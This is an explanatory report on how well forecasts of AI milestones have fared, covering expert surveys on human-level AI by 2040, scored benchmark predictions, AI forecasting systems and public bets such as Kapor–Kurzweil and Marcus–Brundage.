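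Naam disagrees more strongly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. Data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI show it handling much shorter tasks than the forecasts predict, and at OpenAI the gap grew between June and October. But METR's estimate is about Anthropic, and Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail. Naam and METR could both be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if AI greatly speeds up research but still needs people to break the work into short tasks.

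### The forecasts side by side

Only the two figures for AI's impact on society are published probabilities for 2040. The others are either rough estimates based on the published dates or the lowest values those dates allow. A dash means the sources give too little information for either.

| Event | Respondents | Date asked | Probability by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 1,714 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | About 36% |
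| Full automation of labour | 774 AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | About 12% |
| HLMI | AI researchers (1,580 in the whole survey) | December 2024 | About 45% |
| Full automation of labour | AI researchers, same survey | December 2024 | – |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | About 22% |
| Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | – |
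| AI matters at least as much as agriculture | Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | 35% |
| AI matters at least as much as agriculture | Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 31.5% |
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Over 50% |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | Over 50%, without a slowdown |
| AI able to automate all white-collar work | AI Futures Project | November 2026 | At least 35–65%, without a slowdown |

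The institute's experts gave AGI about half the chance that AI researchers gave HLMI, and wording can't easily explain the gap. Their definition of AGI leaves out physical work and allows the system to fail a tenth of tasks and cost five times as much as a person, which should make AGI easier to reach. Other requirements make it harder, since the system has to be on sale and most of the panel has to agree. But the institute also asked a broader mix of people, and many of them may expect slower progress than machine-learning researchers do.

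The institute's panel and the AI Futures Project more clearly disagree. AI that can automate all white-collar work would meet most of the institute's definition of AGI, provided it was on sale at a reasonable price. Even the lowest AI Futures estimate, 35% before 2028, is well above the 22% by 2040 implied by the panel's answers. A one-in-three chance of a slowdown that ruled out such a system before 2028 would lower the 35% to about 23%, which is still slightly above the panel's figure, even though that figure covers 13 more years.

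Some of this gap may be due to timing, since the panel answered before Astra came out and before METR's report on Anthropic. Experts have also tended to underestimate progress over the past 18 months, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. If the institute asks the question again, the new answers will show how much of the gap was due to old information.

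## How accurate have forecasts of AI milestones been?

Predicted dates for human-level AI have so far nearly always been too early. Forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been better. They were far too low in 2021, but by 2025 most were close. Neither record is strong evidence about whether AGI will arrive by 2040, because the failed predictions rarely included probabilities and the accurate forecasts covered only about a year.

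### Dates that passed without human-level AI

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". People often date this prediction to 1965, when it appeared in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Machines could not do all such work by 1980 or by 1985, the two possible deadlines.

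Muehlhauser thinks Simon's prediction was less extreme than the quotation sounds. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. Suppose a machine does ten times as much bookkeeping as a person but only twice as much gardening. A business with few machines would use them for bookkeeping and have people do the gardening. Simon's prediction that machines would be able to do all human work was still wrong by decades, but he wasn't predicting that they would do it all more cheaply than people, which HLMI requires.

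Simon had also said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 40 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach and then surpass human intelligence in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his guess 16 years later, to about 1994, give or take ten years.

One of the best-known failed predictions may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in "three to eight years". Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". But Minsky had written in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

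Other researchers at the time were much less optimistic than Simon or Good. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, one of them expected adult-level AI in 10 years, 16 in 20 years, 20 in 50 years and 26 in more than 50. The median answer was 50 years, which Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, notes is further away than in almost all later surveys. Even so, by the end of 2022, the predictions of 37 of the 63 people who answered had failed.

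### Is AI always twenty years away?

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked the old joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away against a database of 257 predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

The joke had some truth in it, since 21 of the 62 predictions that the paper attributes to experts put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked no different from non-experts' or from past failures. They found little support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive just before they die. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

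The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority or on something else, such as a model. Ray Kurzweil, for instance, was counted as both an expert and a non-expert because he gave reasons on one occasion and not on another. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

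Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The share that put AI 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for researchers who worked specifically on AGI, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. The predictions still clustered after the correction, but the results no longer supported the claim that expertise made no difference.

The sample also has problems. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a version with 65 predictions, after duplicates and entries that weren't really about general AI were removed. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. People who volunteer predictions may also be unusual, since their dates were roughly a decade earlier than those similar people gave in surveys.

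The clustering is a good reason to distrust a date given on its own. AI can first reach human level only once, so people who said "twenty years" in 1970, 1990 and 2010 can't all be right, though the 2010 prediction could still be. A long run of failed predictions shows that those predictors didn't know when human-level AI would arrive, but it doesn't show that it is still far away.

### Forecasts of mathematics and exam scores

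Forecasters who predict test scores can find out within a year or two whether they were right. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. The benchmarks included MATH, a collection of contest problems, and MMLU, the multiple-choice exam also used in the harder Metaculus question.

Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, compared a contest's forecasts of AI benchmark scores for 30 June 2022 with the results. The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest opened. Forecasters expected it to reach 12.7%, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' probability distributions, so the forecasts were overconfident as well as too low.

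The MATH error was so large partly because of luck. Google's Minerva model set the 50.3% record on the day the question resolved. A day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. When progress comes in jumps like this, a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on whether a single result arrives before the deadline. A better forecast would have given more probability to both very little progress and a great deal.

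Hypermind's software also limited how widely people could spread their probabilities. That can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a respected group, for a separate forecast without that limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that MATH scores would exceed 50% by 2026, and Minerva passed that score in 2022.

Forecasters expected image recognition to become robust against deliberate tricks faster than it did. Progress on a video-recognition benchmark was somewhat faster than they expected.

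Forecasts improved the following year, though unevenly. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports a best MATH score of 69.6%, slightly below the middle of the distribution he had published a year earlier. The MMLU result was somewhat above the middle of his forecast. Metaculus was about as accurate as he was. The range forecast by Hypermind included the MATH result, but its MMLU forecast was again far too low.

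The Forecasting Research Institute had held its own contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for four months and rewarded them for persuasive reasoning as well as accuracy. In the opening round, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024. The best score reached 69.6% a year before that deadline. Many of the superforecasters had apparently missed the news about Minerva, and they raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

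Steinhardt judged that the tournament's AI experts had done better than its superforecasters. The 2024 results weren't yet known in 2023, so he compared both groups' forecasts with the latest one from Metaculus. It gave a 25% chance that the score on MATH would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Both figures would have been 5% if the groups had agreed with Metaculus. This comparison mainly shows how much each group disagreed with Metaculus, although Metaculus had an extra year of information.

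*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers a wider range of questions. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Across all the questions, the errors roughly cancelled out. One set of questions was a poor measure of AI progress because it concerned supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations.

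AI systems can also reach a benchmark's ceiling quickly. Epoch AI added a fourth and hardest tier to its FrontierMath test in the summer of 2025, when the best score was about 5%. About 14 months later, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it no longer separated the best systems, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI.

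### The AI 2025 survey

By the end of 2024, people who followed AI closely had become good at forecasting benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or social media posts. Half of the respondents thought high-level machine intelligence would arrive by 2030, and 90% thought it would arrive by 2040.

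| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research (1 matches a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
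| Americans who name computers or technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were nearly exact. But FrontierMath was easier to predict than the table suggests, because while people were still answering, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which had already raised the score to 24%.

Flawed problems may partly explain the overestimate on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this because it estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed. But The Decoder reported that OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed, and found that at least 59% of those had tests that rejected correct answers. That is about a sixth of the benchmark, so a model that had not seen the answers in training might have struggled to score far above 84%, however good it was at programming.

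The forecasters' biggest error was underestimating AI revenue, even though they were unusually optimistic about AI. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $19.2 billion from the correct starting point, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

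Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

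Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the survey, graded her own answers on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She had been too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She forecast revenue of about $17 billion, which was only slightly more accurate than the median forecast.

In January 2026 she tried predicting specific tasks instead. For each of five areas, she named one task that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year and a harder one with about a 20% chance. She reviewed these predictions in August with help from two AI models (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). AI had already achieved a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad and finished a *Pokémon* game in about 50 hours, but it was nowhere near able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, she estimated that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster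 than she had predicted.

Her estimate is informal, and it may be too high for AI progress in general. She chose tasks partly because they were easy to describe precisely, and she notes that such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

### Executives' deadlines and public scorecards

Technology executives have made some of the boldest dated predictions. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists 11 well-known claims about AI, five of which had verdicts by September 2026. One came true, an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It has since become part of the story of a public bet. The site judged these four claims to have failed:

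- **Geoffrey Hinton**, an AI researcher, said in 2016 that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training as radiologists.
- **Dario Amodei**, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025.
- **Elon Musk** predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- **Sam Altman** predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

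The verdict on Hinton depends heavily on the grader's choice of test. AI Forecast Ledger counted his claim as false because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. That increase fairly refutes his career advice, but it doesn't settle whether software could read scans better than a radiologist, since a hospital might keep its radiologists for legal reasons or because they do other work. Altman's claim, as the site words it, is even harder to grade, because it would arguably be true if one company had given one AI agent one clerical job in December 2025.

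A success rate of one in five is weak evidence about technology executives in general. The site focuses on the loudest predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than quieter ones. The sample is also small. If half of all such predictions came true, a random sample of five would still contain at most one success about 19% of the time. Two AI models check the site's verdicts, but these checks don't correct for bias in which predictions are listed.

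Other scorecards have similar limits. The State of AI Report, a yearly industry review, grades its own predictions and concludes that it usually gets the timing wrong rather than the direction. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. This happened later than predicted, which counts as a miss for a forecast with a deadline.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay that forecast AGI by 2027. Of the essay's eight major predictions, it rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong and four as not yet settled. The on-track predictions could still fail, so seven of the eight verdicts are provisional.

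### Do experts expect too little and executives too much?

Many people conclude from this record that specialists underestimate AI's test scores, while public figures expect AI to become general or useful at work sooner than it does. The Hypermind forecasts and the Metaculus tournament give some support to the first claim, as do the failed predictions of Musk, Amodei and Altman to the second.

But the claim about specialists has become less reliable. In the AI 2025 survey, the median forecast was too low on two benchmarks, nearly right on two and too high on one. Cotra, one of the best forecasters in that group, was usually too high. The 2016 survey of 352 AI researchers is an earlier exception. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* says that by 2023 their forecasts for particular tasks looked strikingly accurate, with only one result outside their 90% ranges, but that a second survey in 2022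 made them less impressive. Forecasts about ARC also erred in both directions.

Since then, AI has again progressed faster than some specialists expected. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. In early 2026, it reported that AI had improved at long coding tasks over the previous three to five months faster than the group had expected. Few forecasters expect AI to advance more quickly than this group does, so sceptics are not the only ones who underestimate progress.

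Revenue is the clearest evidence against the claim that people overestimate AI's practical importance. Cotra and the median forecaster both expected about half the actual figure. But revenue doesn't measure how many workers AI replaces, since a firm can pay for an AI assistant for every employee and still employ all of them. Amodei and Altman could therefore be wrong about the workplace in the same year that forecasters underestimated revenue.

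Forecasts of AGI itself have a more basic problem, because until AGI arrives, only those that were too early can be proven wrong. Suppose that in 2010 one person predicts AGI by 2025 and another predicts that it won't arrive until 2060. If it arrives in 2032, the first forecast is off by seven years and the second by 28. But a list of failed forecasts compiled in 2030 would include only the first, even though it was closer.

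The long list of failed dates therefore shows only that many people were much too confident about particular early dates, not that people are too optimistic about AGI in general. This overconfidence is a reason to ask anyone who now says "AGI by 2030" for a probability and for evidence that distinguishes the claim from Simon's.

### Why no record reaches as far as 2040

Nobody has properly scored a forecast of AGI made 14 years ahead, the distance from 2026 to 2040. Simon's prediction had a longer range and was clearly wrong, but he gave no probability, so there is no way to tell whether he was well calibrated. The 1972 poll comes closest to a distribution, but it recorded only the share of experts who expected AI by a given date, and nobody asked them how confident they were. Those shares were 27% by 1992 and 59% by 2022. If they were probabilities, their Brier scores would be 0.07 and 0.34,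 assuming that adult-level AI did not exist in 2022.

Modern forecasts that include probabilities are too recent to score at long range. A 14-year forecast from the 2016 survey of researchers can't be scored until 2030, and one from the Metaculus question that opened in January 2020 can't be scored until 2034. Even then, each would cover only one event, and nearly all forecasters could be wrong about it together.

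Long-range forecasting in other fields offers limited help. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for collections of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found few that he could learn from. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Most forecasts in the best-known study of superforecasters looked only one to six months ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected political and economic forecasts that ran for up to 25 years, and he and his colleagues published results in 2023. Those forecasts cover topics such as borders and nuclear weapons, which have a much longer history than AGI.

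Someone who keeps misjudging next year's scores deserves less trust about AI's future. But accuracy on these scores may not show who is right about AGI. In the AI 2025 survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 and those who expected it later predicted the scores about equally well. Two people can agree that AI will score 90% on a programming test next year and disagree about whether that brings it much closer to doing a programmer's whole job. Only a test of the whole job would show which of them is right.

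Small errors in pace also add up over a long period, and a one-year forecast can't show what pace will last. If progress is 40% faster than a forecaster assumes, which is in the middle of Cotra's range, a milestone expected in 14 years arrives in ten, in 2036 instead of 2040. If progress is 40% slower than assumed, the milestone takes 23 years.

### Could AI forecasters do better?

AI systems have themselves become excellent forecasters of ordinary events. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested leading models on 464 Metaculus questions and found that they appeared to beat the human crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI had drawn level with superforecasters on the institute's own changing set of questions. Hindustan Times reported that on 5 September an AI won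 the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, with other AIs in second and fifth place. The winning AI's developer had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

The questions in that contest were about topics such as the oil price and a hantavirus outbreak, and all of them resolved within about four months. An AI can gain a large advantage over that period by reading more news than a person could. In one survey of people who build AI forecasting systems, the systems that used more research sources tended to score higher, according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. Reading more of today's news is likely to help much less with a question about 2040.

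AI progress also seems unusually hard for both AI and human forecasters to predict. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that often covers forecasting, reports that both groups have underestimated it every year. One failure it lists is from the summer of 2026, when both groups gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of the year.

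Researchers disagree about what the failed forecasts mean. Some treat them as essentially one mistake, because most AI abilities improve together. On this view, forecasters may have been unlucky, and their usual methods could work well again.

Others suspect that the usual forecasting methods don't suit AI. Good forecasters normally start from a base rate and adjust it a little, which works badly if the past is a poor guide. Reasoning from a general theory usually produces worse forecasts, but people who reasoned from the theory that larger models trained on more data keep getting better did well in these years. If this explanation is right, an AI trained to imitate the best human forecasters could be excellent at predicting elections and still expect AGI much later than it arrives.

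Researchers could test AI forecasting over longer periods by removing everything a model knows about recent decades and asking it to predict them. Developers already do something similar over short periods, giving their systems snapshots of old data and checking the forecasts against what happened. Testing a 14-year forecast would require a capable model trained on no data from after 2012, not even later books and articles about earlier events. Researchers could then score thousands of its forecasts immediately. The questions could include whether AGI would arrive by 2026, but researchers would have to agree on whether it had.

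## What have public bets on AGI settled?

Public bets have settled very little about AGI. In three of the best known, sceptics and optimists bet on a typed conversation, a set of economics exams and a list of ten tasks, and none of the deadlines has passed. The exam bet has been the most informative, because the sceptic admitted within three months that he would probably lose.

### Kapor against Kurzweil on the Turing test

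In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet the inventor Ray Kurzweil that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. *Bet 1* (2002), the public record of the wager, puts the stakes at $20,000. The money will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

Alan Turing's 1950 paper left open how long the conversation should last and how expert the judges should be. The two bettors agreed on rules to fill those gaps, set out in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002). A committee with one member from each side and a third from neither side picks three judges and three people to compete with the computer. Each judge exchanges text messages with each of the four candidates for two hours, so a trial takes 24 hours of interviews. The human candidates may not use AI, and all four candidates may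 invent a life story.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

Even a perfect imitator could fail this test. Suppose the judges cannot tell the candidates apart, so they rank them at random, and each judge names the candidate she ranked last as the machine. The computer would pass a trial only 56% of the time. A session has at least three trials, but the published rules do not fix how many the computer must pass, so the committee would have to decide that before the session. In a session of three trials, a perfect imitator would have a 92% chance of success if it had to pass only one, and an 18% chance if it had to pass all three.

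Turing's forecast was much less demanding. He expected that by about 2000 a computer with roughly 125 megabytes of storage would play the game so well that an average questioner would have at most a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes. No program is known to have done this by 2000. In 2014 the organisers of a contest in London claimed that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and fooled a third of the judges. Kurzweil was unimpressed and expected a long period of dubious claims, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014).

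By Turing's five-minute standard, AI has now succeeded comfortably. In the March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, they were right only 27% of the time. But the conditions were far easier than those of the bet:

| | Kapor–Kurzweil bet | March 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | Two hours with each candidate | Five minutes |
| Human competitors | Three | One |
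| Judges | Three, picked by the committee | Students and paid online participants |
| Pass mark | Two of three judges fooled, plus the ranking | Judges pick the real person no more often than by guessing |

If a machine has a 5% chance of giving itself away in each five-minute stretch, it has a 95% chance of getting through a five-minute test but only a 29% chance of getting through a two-hour interview, which has 24 such stretches (0.95²⁴). Its chance of fooling at least two of three judges is then about 21%, before the ranking is considered. This assumes that slips are independent, but it shows how a small weakness could decide the bet.

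Expert judges would also look for weaknesses. In *Can Machines Think Redux*, the blogger Twilight Patriot points out that Turing described a game in which the questioner tries to catch the machine out. The blogger liked to ask chatbots which Super Bowls had a prime number as the winning score. They used to get it wrong and now usually get it right by writing a short program. In Kapor and Kurzweil's test, a quick and perfect answer could hurt a machine's chances as much as a wrong one, because few people could answer that way.

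The 2025 experiment makes a win for Kurzweil more likely, but the bet remains open, with a final session due in 2029. In August 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance at 85%. For the Turing test, the AGI Society's review of Astra listed only evidence from earlier GPT models.

### Caplan against Barnett on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT a D on his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics. He thought that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of the claims made for them, and he saw no reason to expect AI to do better. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and in January 2023 they bet $500.

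Caplan published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which gets one attempt at each. Barnett wins if the AI earns an A or A− on at least five of them. Caplan marks the exams on the scale he uses for students. If Barnett thinks an exam or a mark is unfair, he can appeal to another economist, Alex Tabarrok, who can replace the exam with an earlier one.

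OpenAI released GPT-4 two months later. A reader gave it the midterm that ChatGPT had done badly on, and it scored 73 out of 100, which was an A and would have placed fourth in the class. Caplan wrote in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he would have expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam were a coin toss between an A and a B, Barnett would have had an 11% chance of winning. Caplan now put his own chance of winning at 10–15%, which implies about a 90% chance of an A on each exam if the results are independent.

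The evidence came so early because the exams, the marking scheme and the students' scores already existed, and anyone with access to a new model could run the test. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett marked GPT-4's answers himself and also gave it an A, although he was not yet sure that it could win the bet.

The clear terms also made it easy to check for cheating. Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post about the exam, so he tried a midterm for a course he had never taught before. GPT-4 got the highest score in the class, and Caplan concluded in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that its performance was genuine.

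Caplan concluded that base rates had been a poor guide and that this software was an exception to the usual rule about new technology. But he did not concede the bet, and the Metaculus question *When will Bryan Caplan first announce that he lost a bet?* (2020) was still open in October 2024. The bet is therefore nearly decided but not yet settled.

The terms have a weakness, since Caplan marks the exams and has money on the result. GPT-4 lost five of 15 points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. A reader complained that Caplan was marking down a political disagreement. In this case, Caplan's stake strengthens the evidence, because he gave a system top marks even though they counted against him in the bet. An outside judge matters more when a bettor claims his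 own success. *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* describes a bet about AI-generated pictures. The optimist announced in September 2022 that he had met the target of three correct pictures out of five, but the evaluators accepted only one.

Barnett also took the other side in 2022, when he and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who thought AI might become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, according to updates to their *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. Their concessions showed only that they had lost under the terms they chose, not that dangerous AI had arrived.

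### Marcus against Brundage on ten tasks

The bet that comes closest to defining AGI is between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about AI like ChatGPT, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* sets out the terms they agreed on 30 December 2024. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, which both consider strong evidence that the "general" in AGI has been achieved. The loser will give money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage does.

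A panel that both sides accept will decide the bet, and it can take months. One system doesn't have to do all the tasks, but ten completely separate systems won't qualify. The judges should ask whether each task is feasible with modest resources, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can count even if nobody has attempted it by the deadline, which avoids the problem that Metaculus has with its Atari game, but the judges may then have to estimate what a system could have done.

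The table gives the evidence that comes closest to each task, most of it from tests designed for other purposes.

| Task | Nearest evidence | What a pass would take |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, laugh in the right places and explain its twists | GPT-5 earned 4 of 10 points for visual processing and 6 of 10 for hearing in 2025 | Reliable answers about unseen films |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Metaculus forecasters gave 99% for success before 2030 | Insight beyond the literal text |
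| Write short biographies and obituaries | GPT-5 earned 4 of 10 points in an area that includes not inventing facts | *New York Times* quality with no obvious inventions |
| Learn almost any new video game in minutes or hours | Astra beat the median player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels | Success in ordinary games, including original puzzles |
| Write persuasive legal briefs | Astra scored 59.3% on the professional tasks in Agents' Last Exam, by OpenAI's figures | Sound arguments with no invented cases |
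| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, by OpenAI's figures | Reliable results from a non-expert's instructions |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No comparable score | The judges' opinion of fiction and non-fiction |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No comparable score | The judges' opinion |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | An OpenAI model's proposed Navier–Stokes proof | Confirmation, and little human involvement |
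| Convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Astra formalised that proof | 20 successes on 20 papers |

On 3 September 2026, the day Astra came out, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He is a party to the bet, and the panel might be more generous, particularly about the novel. *2025 in AI predictions* records his more cautious forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. By his own count, that forecast was correct.

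Days after that post, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open mathematical question about the equations of fluid flow. The AGI Society reported on 10 September that an internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and that OpenAI had then used Astra to formalise and verify it. Outside experts had not yet confirmed the result at that time.

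If the proof is correct, it is probably the best candidate so far for the discovery task. The judges would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science here, since it has no Nobel Prize, and find out how much people helped and what it cost. It should matter less that OpenAI had not released the model, because the bet is only about whether such systems exist.

Converting one proof is impressive but falls well short of what the conversion task requires. Marcus and Brundage first asked for "arbitrary" proofs, then softened the wording after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The AI now has to get all 20 of 20 papers right, and the papers must come from different areas and rely mainly on results already in formal libraries. A system that succeeds on each paper 98% of the time would pass 67% of the time (0.98²⁰).

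Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he needs at least one of the prize-winning book, the prize-winning screenplay and the Nobel-level discovery. If AI has a 30% chance at each of these three and a 90% chance at each of the other seven, and the results are independent, it has about a 40% chance of completing at least eight. The Navier–Stokes result could improve his chances considerably if the judges accept it, but he would still need either all seven of the more likely tasks or another of the hardest three.

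### What bargaining does to a definition

To agree on a bet, opponents have to replace slogans with conditions under which each could imagine losing. Caplan did this again with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, who suspected that AI would make the world economy either boom or collapse. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan dismissed that summary of their disagreement as "vague poetry". They agreed that Karnofsky wins if world output in any year through 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Output would have to grow about 7.2% a year to quadruple by 2044.

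An opponent in a bet also catches loopholes in the terms. A company that announces AGI can choose its own test, but Kurzweil had to accept two-hour interviews and a ranking. Caplan and Karnofsky agreed on how to count the output of AI that builds things in outer space for its own purposes.

Bargaining produces a test that both parties accept, which may not be the best description of AGI. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, partly because Brundage had paid less attention to robotics. That was a sensible reason to exclude them from a bet, but it doesn't bear on whether a general intelligence should be able to cook. They kept three tasks that almost no human could do. A reader commented that those tasks go well beyond AGI and that Marcus had got a good deal.

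Some proposed bets never reach agreed terms. In June 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) publicly offered Musk a bet about the future of AI. Musk later forecast that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stakes to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*). Musk does not appear to have accepted either offer. Agreed terms would have made his forecast much easier to judge. *2025 in AI predictions* later rated it "mostly false", but noted that AI's uneven abilities made it hard to assess.

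### Do the stakes show what people believe?

The odds of a bet give at most a limit on each person's probability of winning. Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, so the bet makes financial sense for him only if his chance of winning is above 91%. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so he could be almost certain that he will win. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

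Even the limit is doubtful here, because Marcus and Brundage have each promised to donate their amount whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still gives away $20,000, but he picks the charity. He is therefore risking only control over a donation, which someone might do at poor odds to draw attention to a forecast.

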